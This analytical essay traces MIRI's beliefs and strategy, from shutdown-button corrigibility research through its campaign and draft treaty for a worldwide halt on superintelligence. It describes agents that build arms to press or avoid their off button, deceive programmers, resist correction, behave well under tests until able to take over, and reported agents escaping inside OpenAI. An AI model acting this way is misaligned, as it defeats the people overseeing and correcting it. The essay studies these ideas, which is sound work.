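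Soares and colleagues describe another failure, in which the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected score given no press would be 10, and f would give it the same 10 when the arm pressed the button. The agent therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so that the programmers would press the button for it.

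They thought a better theory of counterfactuals might solve the coin problem, but that the crane problem was harder because it comes from the compensation itself. Armstrong's own version avoids the crane problem, but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. They concluded that nobody yet had a solution. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein 2024) has since proposed making shutdown the AI's goal, so that an AI which learned to escape human control would switch itself off. Such an AI might still manipulate people into pressing the button, but Goldstein argues that this problem is not so serious.

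### What the work needed to be true

The work on the shutdown button would have had little point unless powerful AI would behave at least roughly like an agent with goals. A system without goals would have no reason to protect or press its button. But MIRI's researchers were not strongly committed to their mathematical model of an agent. Soares and colleagues said that the eventual theory would probably look nothing like theirs and might abandon utility maximisation altogether. They still expected that, in any framework, an intelligent agent's incentives to deceive its programmers would be difficult to prevent. In saying this, they came close to writing down which of their beliefs were core and which belonged to the belt of assumptions they could revise.

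They also rejected the simple fix of penalising the agent for deceiving people, arguing that a penalty would only give it a reason to look for kinds of deception that the penalty's definition had missed. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They didn't want an agent that was trying to get round its programmers, even if it was sure to fail. A group that expected to keep a hostile AI under control would have had less reason to be so strict.

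The agenda also assumed that people had to understand the problem before they built the machine. Soares and Fallenstein thought engineers might reach superintelligence with methods they poorly understood, but that probably nobody could align the result. Theory would not have to come first if engineers could safely find and fix faults as they appeared. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* thought safety and capability had to develop together, and that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, had objected similarly in a 2008 comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He added that solving safety would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI, so anyone who insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win the race.

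MIRI also had to think that a small number of theorists might succeed in time, though not that they probably would. Soares and Fallenstein chose problems partly because few other people were working on them, which is Kitcher's reasoning about crowded methods. In 2018 Soares gave a similar reason for avoiding outreach. He thought it could be very valuable, but many others were already doing it. MIRI's neglect of politics in these years is therefore poor evidence that it thought politics useless, and its later campaign for a worldwide halt was less of a reversal than it may seem.

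### Rockets without Newton

Yudkowsky defended this approach in a 2018 dialogue, *The Rocket Alignment Problem*. It takes place in a world that has aeroplanes but has not discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics. Beth, who works at an institute much like MIRI, thinks a rocket pointed at the Moon and launched will not get there. Alfonso thinks the pilot can simply steer on the way. He can't see why Beth's institute studies a cannonball circling a perfectly round, airless Earth when no one plans to fire spacecraft out of cannons.

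Beth knows that nobody will. She argues that anyone who could plan a flight to the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it's alarming that nobody can solve it. She is trying to get the chance of success above roughly zero, not to raise it from 99% to 100%. She also suspects that steering fins stop working high up, so a pilot who starts on a bad course won't be able to correct it.

The dialogue is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the shutdown button as unrealistic. It is much weaker as an argument that theory must come first, because readers already know that rockets need Newton's mechanics, while nobody knows whether minds have a comparable theory or whether a few people could find one quickly. Soares wrote that most of his colleagues did not expect a solution to be nearly as compact as calculus. Engineers can test rockets one at a time and survive the failures, so the comparison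 supports MIRI only if a failure with superintelligence would be final, which the dialogue takes for granted.

### Closed research, 2017 to 2020

MIRI also worked on problems outside agent foundations. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed problems in making learning systems do what their operators want. MIRI gave its original agenda the title "agent foundations" in 2016, partly to distinguish it from this parallel agenda, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

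In 2017 MIRI started a more ambitious programme that relied much more on hands-on programming and needed engineers as well as mathematicians. It later hired Edward Kmett, a prolific developer in the programming language Haskell. In 2018 Soares said the aim was to find new foundations for optimisation that people could understand and align from the outset. These would be an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by making many small adjustments to reduce their errors. He did not expect the new methods to recognise pictures of cats any time soon.

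Soares called the purpose of all this work "deconfusion", which meant learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He wrote that as a child he was puzzled that infinity plus 8 is still infinity, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he was no longer confused, because he had learned the better concepts that later mathematicians worked out. He hoped MIRI could develop better concepts for ideas such as "optimisation" and "aiming" an AI at a task. He was optimistic about the new programme, and wrote that nobody involved expected it to end soon.

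In the same update he announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. One worry was that an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He thought it would be safe to publish something like interval arithmetic, which computes with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, because it makes a calculation more trustworthy without making it faster. But an insight might instead resemble probability theory, which can't sort pictures by itself but was central to the discovery of methods that can. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which of the two a new idea would be like.

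Soares also had a more practical reason for the policy. Researchers who expected to publish were avoiding whole areas of thought in case they found something dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely on retreats where everyone had agreed not to share anything. He expected the policy to make it substantially harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get useful criticism.

A group that accepts such drawbacks probably means what it says about the risk. But MIRI had more money by 2018 than before, and Soares said this was part of why it could now afford the policy. Two years later, MIRI announced its own failure. This is evidence that it wasn't using secrecy to hide a lack of results, because a group doing that would have had little reason to make the announcement.

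In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Progress had been too slow for the time they thought was left. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in total that year, and some of the staff who had worked on the project were leaving. A MIRI employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* later called the push "absolutely the right bet", though it had produced essentially nothing. The employee considered the earlier agent foundations work a clear success.

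Outsiders can do little to check either judgement, because they can't ask what must be true for a piece of work to make sense without knowing what the work was. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris said that his part in the programme involved thinking about various kinds of mathematics and implementing things. MIRI kept publishing some of its other research, but warned that this was not representative of the whole. The evidence for what MIRI believed between 2017 and 2020 is therefore mostly its leaders' own statements, which a study of conduct should be able to check. Outsiders can be more certain that MIRI started the programme, paid for it and gave it up.

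### What MIRI kept

Soares did not know why the programme had failed. The researchers might have carried it out badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. Lakatos's physicist faced the same choice when a planet departed from its predicted path, and he never blamed Newton's theory. Soares was willing to suspect the theory, although he and many of his colleagues still had some hope in it. So the theory behind this particular programme was probably in the protective belt, among the assumptions that MIRI could revise.

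MIRI could also give up its mathematical model of an agent without giving up its core beliefs. Soares and colleagues had been ready to abandon the model in 2015, and by 2020 other MIRI researchers were revising it. Abram Demski had written a case against utility functions, and Scott Garrabrant had developed a framework that no longer took the boundary between an agent and its surroundings for granted. MIRI could also do without its confidence that a few theorists could succeed in time. It had already begun adding engineers in 2017, and in 2020 its leaders gave up the programme that had seemed most likely to work.

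The belief that a superintelligent agent will resist correction by default persisted from 2003 to 2020. But the failure of MIRI's research hardly tested it, because if mathematicians can't design an agent that accepts correction, that is no reason to think such agents are common.

MIRI's leaders continued to believe that people must understand such a system before they build it, even after their own approach to understanding had failed. That failure gave them a good reason to lower their standard and join the many researchers who were trying to make neural networks safer with the methods available, but they refused. In the 2020 update, they said that they were still pessimistic about most other proposals and that their next projects were unlikely to resemble the ones popular elsewhere. They may simply have judged those proposals correctly, and whether they considered neural networks fairly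 is a separate dispute. But of everything MIRI took for granted in these years, this belief is the best candidate for its core, because its leaders kept it when giving it up would have opened far more work to them.

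## MIRI's turn to a worldwide halt

After their research programme failed in 2020, MIRI's leaders had no plan they believed in, but they saw the danger much as before. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) explains that danger to newcomers, and its argument rests on five claims.

MIRI expects AI progress to continue well past the human level. It cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go from scratch, without seeing any human games, and played better than any human within three days. MIRI also thinks a system as generally capable as a person would probably lead to superintelligence quickly, partly because AI would speed up AI research.

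MIRI argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, because completing a long task in an unpredictable world requires repeatedly finding ways around obstacles. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans when its opponent interferes with them, but it keeps trying to win whatever the opponent does. A far more capable system of this kind would resist correction, as Soares and Fallenstein had already argued.

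MIRI also claims that these goals would very likely be the wrong ones, because developers can train a system to behave well but can't choose or check what it is ultimately trying to do. MIRI compares this to training a tiger not to eat its keeper, which doesn't make the tiger care whether the keeper lives. Tests wouldn't reveal bad goals, because a clever system that had them would behave well until it had a real chance to take over. Developers would therefore have to get the goals right the first time they built a system that could take over.

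MIRI argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone because it would take the resources that people need to live. It would need no more malice than a builder clearing crabgrass from a construction site. Finally, MIRI claims that governments can still prevent this if they act aggressively enough. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90% if they don't.

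The claims about capability, goals and lethality make up MIRI's stated core, but MIRI does not hold every part of them equally firmly. When *The Problem* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected to the idea of a quick jump to vastly superhuman AI. The critic argued that if AIs about as good as humans existed for several years first, people would face the superhuman ones in a very different world. Someone who had apparently helped write *The Problem* replied that this was a bad place to exaggerate and leaned towards rewriting the passage. The speed of the jump is therefore probably in the belt.

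### Why MIRI changed its work

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would now probably take priority over research. MIRI would try to make it more likely that the major governments would agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users.

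Bourgon gave two reasons for the change. One was that MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AI with general human abilities was nine years away.

The other reason was that MIRI had more hope of persuading the public and governments. In March 2023 Yudkowsky had published an article in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and it was the most visited page on the magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader began by asking everyone present for their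 probability of doom.

Both reasons concern what might work, not how dangerous AI is. Let D be the probability that superintelligence would be disastrous by default, r the chance that MIRI's research would prevent the disaster, and h the chance that its campaigning would. Research is worth D × r to MIRI and campaigning is worth D × h, so MIRI should switch once h is greater than r, whatever D is. If r falls from 5% to 1% while h rises from 1% to 2%, a group that puts D at 30% has the same reason to switch as one that puts it at 95%. (This leaves out what would be lost through a halt if AI turned out to be safe, so it doesn't hold for very small D.) MIRI's turn to a halt was therefore a change in its belt, the beliefs it holds about what might work, and an observer can learn little from it about how sure MIRI is of the danger.

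Bourgon wrote that the new plan was "very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan MIRI knew of was even less likely to do so.

One of his colleagues disagreed with the choice, and he printed her objection in the notes. She signed it only as Lisa, but Harlan Stewart, who wrote MIRI's newsletter, named Lisa Thiergart that April as its research manager. Thiergart agreed that campaigning could help in the short term, but thought MIRI was better suited to research. She wanted it to hire more people for experimental work and to help write safety standards. She also expected to achieve more by convincing scientific advisers and decision-makers at AI companies than by hoping for substantial regulation within three years.

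MIRI moved partway towards Thiergart's view. By April 2024 she and Peter Barnett were setting up a Technical Governance Team to study how rules for AI could work in practice. Her objection was about where MIRI could be most useful, and she did not dispute the danger, so it does not suggest a split over core beliefs.

Meanwhile, MIRI's mathematical work shrank. In January 2024 the agent foundations team was as large as before, though MIRI had not tried to expand it. Later that year one of MIRI's communications staff wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". By the time of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the employee who praised the team was writing about it in the past tense. So MIRI largely gave up even the research that its staff still considered a success.

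MIRI still believed that people must understand a superintelligence before they build it, though its campaign to stop anyone from building one did little to test that belief.

### "Shut it Down"

In May 2024, Gretta Duleba, who managed MIRI's communications, set out the campaign in its *2024 Communications Strategy*. Under the heading "Shut it Down", she wrote that MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to end development of the most advanced AI systems worldwide.

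Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic and to ask only for what politicians already found thinkable. She thought they meant well but rejected the advice. She wrote that plenty of other organisations were already taking that approach, and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI. She also feared that the usual political bargaining would weaken any law until it no longer worked. She accepted that some people would discount what MIRI said or stop inviting it to meetings.

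Since MIRI refuses to bargain, it probably thinks that most small measures achieve almost nothing, because somebody would still build a superintelligence. If each modest regulation made extinction a little less likely, it would make sense to bargain for as many as possible.

If governments won't stop AI development now, MIRI asks them to prepare an "off switch", meaning the laws, inspections and technical controls that would let them stop it later. They would have to find out who is doing advanced AI work, track the chips, and confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites. MIRI hopes people who oppose a halt will still support this, because governments could use the same controls in smaller emergencies, for example if AI systems got stuck in loops with one another and slowed the internet. MIRI admits that an off switch would prevent extinction only if somebody used it soon enough.

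The governance team has compared this plan with three others: light regulation like today's, an American national project to reach advanced AI first, and a standoff in which countries sabotage one another's projects. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the team concluded that only an off switch, probably followed by a long halt, avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

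### The draft agreement

In November 2025 the governance team published a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues presented a version without the appendices at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI.

The United States and China would lead the agreement and would at first be the only members of its executive council, which would have to decide unanimously. Scher and colleagues think the halt must eventually cover every country. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

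The agreement would forbid its members to develop or deploy superintelligence. Nobody knows how large a training run would have to be to produce a dangerous system, so the drafters set cautious limits on computing. They measure it in floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The limits below come from Scher and colleagues, except the one on "post-training" (the further training of an existing model), which comes from MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty.

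| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Post-training with more than 10²³ operations | Prohibited |
| Any training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

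The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train its model R1, about four times the limit. By 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, over ten times the limit.

Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own a cluster of about that size. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. At half that speed, sixteen of them would need about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. So the owner of an unmonitored cluster of that size could secretly do a training run that needed approval, but would struggle to do a prohibited one.

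Limits on computing would not be enough for long, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²² in about 4.2 years, and anyone could then train it without approval. A month after the treaty appeared, a post on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* argued that the computing needed to match existing models might fall 60-fold a year. The same hundredfold drop would then take less than fourteen months.

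The agreement would therefore also restrict research on better methods of training general AI, more efficient AI chips, and ways of spreading a training run over many sites. Officials would prohibit some of this work and supervise the rest. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that they are not excited about doing it. They expect the restrictions to affect few people, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to this research.

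The United States and China would verify each other's compliance. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and informants, and the owners of large clusters would have to move them to monitored sites. New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, and both American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve each monitored training run. Members could also demand inspections at short notice, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers.

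If a country or group tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could use trade restrictions, sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved. A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but the others could use that time to make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

People could keep using the AI models they already have. Developers could still build specialised systems for self-driving cars, medical diagnosis or factories, and almost all home computing would be unaffected.

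Scher and colleagues concede that the world would lose some of the benefits of better AI, that the United States would give up its lead, and that a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They think even the risk of abuse would be worse in a race, which might put one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They also acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement.

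### What must be true for a halt to make sense

People can support this agreement without believing that extinction is nearly certain. Scher and colleagues argue mostly from a 10% chance, which they say many experts accept, and point out that nuclear regulators take strict precautions against much less likely disasters. One commenter on the 2024 update, who had been arguing with MIRI since 2011, put the chance of doom from an alignment failure at about half and thought this more than enough to justify a pause. Scher and colleagues add that a halt would help with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power, so some people might support it without worrying about misaligned AI.

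The length of the halt is more informative, because a group would ask for a halt of decades only if it thought the problem was very hard. Scher and colleagues say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that preparing for a much longer one would be wise. In *The Problem*, MIRI wrote that alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. A group that plans to lift the halt eventually must also think the problem can be solved. MIRI seems to think so, since Bourgon and Duleba both wrote that it would be a tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

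### One careful project

In a September 2025 blog article, MIRI considered what would happen if countries banned all advanced AI development except for a single project, run by an international group under tight controls. Companies and countries would not be racing each other, so nobody would have to hurry, and criminals would find it much harder to get hold of the system. MIRI still concluded that by far the most likely outcome is that everyone dies (MIRI, 2025).

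The September article may not represent the views of MIRI as a whole. Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorse some pieces on the blog on MIRI's behalf, while others belong to a Single Author Series and represent only the views of whoever wrote them. It isn't clear that the September article has this endorsement.

But there is other evidence that MIRI would refuse such a project. Scher and colleagues consider a joint global project as an alternative to their agreement and reject it, along with the other alternatives. In *The Problem*, which MIRI wrote in its own name, it doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could pick out a method of alignment that would not kill everyone. It argues that too few experts can recognise a fatal proposal, and that whoever ran the programme would have to find them among many people with strong reasons to oversell their own ideas. The experts would then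 need the power to keep rejecting every proposal, if necessary.

If MIRI mainly feared racing or misuse, it would have good reason to welcome a single careful project, which would remove most of both dangers. Its refusal makes sense if it thinks that even careful people would not know how to align what they were building. The refusal is therefore much more probable if MIRI's core belief is about human inability than if it is about competition or bad actors. The call for a halt fits all of these beliefs, so it is much weaker evidence of which one is MIRI's core belief.

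MIRI was once less pessimistic about what people could do. In 2013 Yudkowsky wanted to gather a small group to solve the problem. Bourgon wrote that until recently MIRI had put much more hope in using aligned AI to prevent others from building dangerous systems than in an international agreement. The commenter who had argued with MIRI since 2011 remembered thinking at the time that MIRI was too confident it could solve alignment quickly, but he now thought it was probably too confident that alignment was hard.

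The belief in human inability grew out of MIRI's changes of work, and MIRI's own failure was part of the evidence for it. A core belief should predate such changes and survive them. Lakatos allowed that a core can harden slowly, and this belief may be doing so, but it is less than fifteen years old and MIRI's leaders formed it by changing their minds.

MIRI's staff also describe circumstances in which they would accept something like a single project. In the discussion of the 2024 update, a person writing as a member of MIRI said that if AI were easy to use safely for a concrete task such as building nanotechnology, the priority would be to use AI to stop anybody else from destroying the world. Scher and colleagues suggest that one condition for ending the halt might be a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with due caution. MIRI's staff evidently object to starting such a project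 before anyone knows how to do it safely, rather than to centralisation itself.

### Smarter people first

According to a note to the 2024 update, Yudkowsky and Soares both believe that humanity should not attempt alignment at all at its present level of intelligence. They think it should first find ways to make people more intelligent, for example by uploading, which means running a copy of a person's brain on a computer. Those people could then work out how to align AI.

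Soares also saw a practical advantage in enhancing people. He thought regulators may struggle to tell when superintelligence has become safe to build, but could much more easily judge whether an enhancement method had worked, and a mistake there would be far less dangerous.

This proposal is the clearest sign that Yudkowsky and Soares think the obstacle is human ability, since people who thought that alignment lacked only money, time or caution would have no reason to make it. It is better evidence of their views than of MIRI's as a whole. Bourgon noted that people at MIRI had different levels of hope about alignment research, and MIRI says in *The Problem* that alignment might take generations of researchers, which suggests that people of ordinary intelligence might manage it eventually. MIRI's staff seem to share the weaker belief that nobody alive now is likely to manage it before a company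 builds superintelligence.

Commenters on the update raised several problems with enhancement. One thought that selecting embryos for intelligence would work, but only over decades or generations. Another replied that scientists already knew of enough genetic variants to raise the IQ of embryos by about 30 points. Uploading drew stronger objections. One commenter wrote that whoever owned the server would have absolute power over the uploaded person, and another argued that a copied brain would itself be a dangerous superintelligence once people had sped it up and modified it.

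Somebody also asked why MIRI wasn't funding research on enhancement if its leaders believed in it. The reply was that MIRI was unlikely to do this research itself, as opposed to encouraging others to do it. This is defensible, since MIRI has few if any biologists and enhancement would be useless without a halt to allow time for it. Still, MIRI has spent its money and staff on the halt, so the enhancement proposal is better evidence of what its leaders think of alignment than of what they plan to do.

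### What would make MIRI stop

Scher and colleagues name conditions that might end the halt. Alignment researchers would need a record of several years of solving problems in their field. Experts would have to agree that the methods worked on superintelligence, and governments would need strong protection against misuse. The person who wrote about the campaign as a member of MIRI similarly admitted that they would be much less keen on government intervention if people were likely to solve alignment in time.

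But MIRI's own argument makes it hard to see how researchers could produce that record. *The Problem* argues that no amount of testing in toy environments can show whether a superintelligence is friendly. Researchers might develop a theory that predicts how a system will behave after training, but they could test it properly only once, on a system that was already able to take over. If so, several years of success with weaker systems would prove little, and experts who agreed because of that success might all be wrong. MIRI could answer that a good theory would earn trust by correctly predicting how systems change as they become more capable. Scher and colleagues leave the exact conditions open to debate, so it isn't yet clear whether any realistic result would satisfy them.

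A critic of the communications strategy complained more broadly that MIRI's theories seem unfalsifiable because its researchers rarely predict anything new that should happen before the disaster. Someone replied that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 even though they can't forecast the weather two months ahead. Another commenter pointed out that anyone with a forecast for 2100 almost always has forecasts for 2040 and 2070 as well. That seems right, and MIRI's theory ought to imply something about the systems that come before superintelligence, even if MIRI can't predict every step on the way.

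### The campaign in 2025 and 2026

MIRI's campaign has grown since 2024. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. That December MIRI (2025) announced its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million, and reported that Bourgon had just testified to the Canadian House of Commons.

In June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service. Its writers cover jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, hoping to make readers who don't yet worry about extinction more willing to listen. MIRI also told its supporters about a march in San Francisco and asked them to press their representatives for a halt. Duleba had written in 2024 that MIRI would not invest in protests and that only "the full unvarnished message" would do. MIRI has become somewhat more flexible about how it reaches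 people, but it still asks governments for a halt.

In 2026, MIRI had new events to cite in support of its case. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien described how AI agents had broken loose inside OpenAI, got onto the internet and, by July, started hacking other companies. That autumn MIRI told its supporters that the global conversation about AI had begun. It cited these incidents, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and calls for a possible slowdown from the heads of AI companies and more than a thousand of their employees.

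On its website, MIRI calls for AI development to stop altogether until somebody has solved alignment. A slowdown would instead suit a group that mainly feared companies were moving too fast to be careful.

In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* reported that Soares had not paid into his retirement account for a decade. He must therefore have stopped in about 2016, when MIRI was still working on mathematics and still had hope for it. He has since changed his mind about what to do, but he apparently took the danger as seriously then as he does now.

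### Whether MIRI has fixed beliefs

Bourgon wrote in the 2024 update that MIRI should not make fixed beliefs part of its identity, and that if an old, "stereotypical" MIRI belief or strategy turned out to be wrong, "we should just ditch" it.

MIRI's history gives this some support. It gave up its founding aim of speeding up AI, then a research programme that it had expected to last for years, and then most of its research. It also printed a senior colleague's dissent in the document that announced its new strategy. But the employee who looked back on these projects during the 2025 fundraiser said that different people had championed each project. The employee called MIRI "nearly a ship of Theseus", after the puzzle about a ship whose planks are replaced one by one. If so, some of MIRI's changes of direction may have come from changes of staff, and they don't show that any one person gives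 up beliefs quickly.

Bourgon also made an exception when he described MIRI as a place for people who care deeply about humanity's future and "share a loose set of intuitions" about how hard it will be to develop smarter-than-human AI safely. He did not list those intuitions, but the beliefs MIRI has held since 2003 are likely candidates. MIRI has changed its plans several times in response to failures and events, but since then it has consistently believed that superintelligence would be dangerous by default.

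MIRI's hiring also helps to keep those intuitions in place. Duleba wanted her first few writers to be excellent communicators who used only valid arguments and already shared MIRI's perspective. She admitted that such people were hard to find, and hoped to relax the last requirement later by training good writers in MIRI's views. Most campaigning organisations hire people who agree with them, but at MIRI this means that the people best placed to notice a mistake in its old beliefs were mostly hired partly for holding those beliefs.

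## Whether deep learning changed MIRI's core

MIRI's leaders formed their main beliefs about superintelligence in the 2000s, when nobody knew how engineers would build it. Many AI programs of earlier decades followed rules that people had written, an approach called symbolic AI. Today's powerful systems are built with deep learning, in which developers train neural networks by gradient descent. Nobody can tell what such a network will do just by reading the billions of numbers inside it.

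Like most AI researchers in 2008, Yudkowsky thought deep learning had little potential, and he doubted neural networks for years, as Clara Collier recounts in *More Was Possible* (2025), an Asterisk review of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He has since admitted the mistake. How long he held this view is less clear. A critic in the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* remembered him still preferring symbolic AI in about 2015 or 2016, but later looked up the old exchanges and warned that this memory was unreliable. Yudkowsky also criticized traditional symbolic AI in his early writing.

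MIRI changed its projects in 2020 and 2024, but its claims were still about the same imagined machines. Deep learning changed the machines, so it tested MIRI's beliefs more than either change of projects did.

### The same conclusion for different reasons

Collier argues that modern AI differs completely from what Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, in its design, its training and what it needs to progress, yet "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed". She worries about superintelligence herself, and thinks MIRI's older case makes sense on its own terms.

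Collier's best example concerns an AI's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that modern AIs will end up with strange values because developers grow them rather than craft them, and so can't write their values in by hand. But Collier points out that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that people would craft AIs. By her account, he argued then that an AI's values would change suddenly as it improved itself into a superintelligence. If that is right, it hardly matters how people built the weaker system.

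She also thinks growing AIs might make them safer, because developers train them on human writing, which is full of human values. When chatbots have acted against people's interests, their behaviour has been easy to understand. For example, they flatter users because flattery keeps people coming back, which makes the company money.

A MIRI researcher replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (short for the book's title) and remembered the old argument as broader than a sudden change during self-improvement. In the researcher's account, nobody knew how to write down the right values or design a process that would arrive at them. The researcher also reported that Yudkowsky used to worry about a near miss, such as an AI that cared about love, happiness and fun but not about music or freedom. He now thinks current methods are too crude to get that close. In his view, training might make an AI value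 roughly the right things in familiar situations, but what it valued most in unfamiliar ones would be far from what anyone had hoped.

So Collier is right that MIRI's conclusion stayed the same, but some of the reasons for it changed. Lakatos would call this an ordinary change to the protective belt. The change would be a poor one if Yudkowsky made it only to save the conclusion.

### "Never a crux"

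Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered the same charge in the fundraiser discussion, while noting that he could not speak for Yudkowsky. He wrote that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning "was never a crux", meaning that MIRI's conclusion never depended on it. On his account, Yudkowsky claims that any system powerful enough to do what people most want from AI, such as ending wars or greatly extending life, is far easier to build without care for people than with it. On this view, building one that cares would be hard even for engineers who understood every part of their machine, and deep learning makes it harder because engineers lack that understanding.

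What MIRI's researchers wrote before deep learning was clearly the dominant approach supports Sabien, even though people often say that a failed prediction never mattered. The 2014 agenda already allowed for superintelligence built by poorly understood methods, and the 2015 paper on the shutdown button did not make the danger depend on its own model of an agent.

But Sabien allowed for an exception, that some particular design might make reliable alignment possible at all. MIRI acted on this idea between 2017 and 2020, when it funded a search for alternatives to gradient descent. The design of an AI therefore mattered a good deal to MIRI's hopes of a solution, even if it had little effect on MIRI's view of the danger.

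Anyone who counts deep learning as bad news must be able to say that the alternative would have been better news. Suppose that in 2008 somebody put the chance of disaster at 80%, and thought engineers were equally likely to build powerful AI by hand or to grow it. If they would have put the chance at 90% for grown AI, they must have put it at 70% for hand-built AI, because the two have to average 80%. MIRI can say that hand-built AI would have been better news, and its spending in those years suggests it believed this. This also helps answer a suspicion that readers may have about the reply. Because it treats hand-built AI as dangerous and grown AI as more dangerous still, they may think MIRI would have counted any outcome in its favour.

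The same rule applies to good news. Collier recalls Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time. AI systems have spent years in that range. If a sudden leap was one reason to expect disaster, gradual progress should have made Yudkowsky somewhat less worried. It may have done so, and other news may then have made him more worried again, but MIRI's leaders have not shown how these changes add up to a probability of disaster still above 90%.

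### Whether near-certainty needs more detail

Another critic in the fundraiser discussion thought Sabien was defending an easier claim than the one in the book. It is reasonable to say that superintelligence will be hard to make safe, but Yudkowsky and Soares say it would almost certainly kill everyone. An AI could be unsafe without killing everyone, could defeat humanity and still make a deal with it, or could have no concerns of its own and work as a tool. MIRI has arguments against each of these possibilities, but the critic thought those arguments would have to rest on details of how real AI works.

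Sabien warned against relying on what one can imagine. He also compared the problem to a game against the chess program Stockfish, where anybody can predict that Stockfish will win even though nobody can predict its moves. This is a fair defence of making a confident forecast without knowing the details. It helps less with the critic's question, because Stockfish is designed to beat its opponent, and Sabien and the critic disagree partly about whether a superintelligence would be humanity's opponent.

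MIRI usually mentions methods when it states its conclusion. In *The Problem*, it predicts extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". Those methods are deep learning, so critics can fairly ask what deep learning does.

Much of this depends on how predictable the results of training are. An AI's design and training data may shape it in regular ways, which developers could learn from ordinary experiments on weaker systems. Or it may be that small accidents during training can produce very different minds, even from the same data. Nobody in 2006 could have worked out which was true from a description of gradient descent. If training is regular, the general argument for danger could be sound even if near-certainty about that danger is wrong.

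Collier thinks the near-certainty also depends on a sudden jump in ability. She answers the argument that people must align a superintelligence on the first try by saying that they can learn from nonfatal failures if AI improves gradually. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump. The MIRI researcher agreed, and compared the situation to an asteroid heading for Earth. People already know a lot about spacecraft, and all of it would help, but they might still have only one chance to deflect the asteroid.

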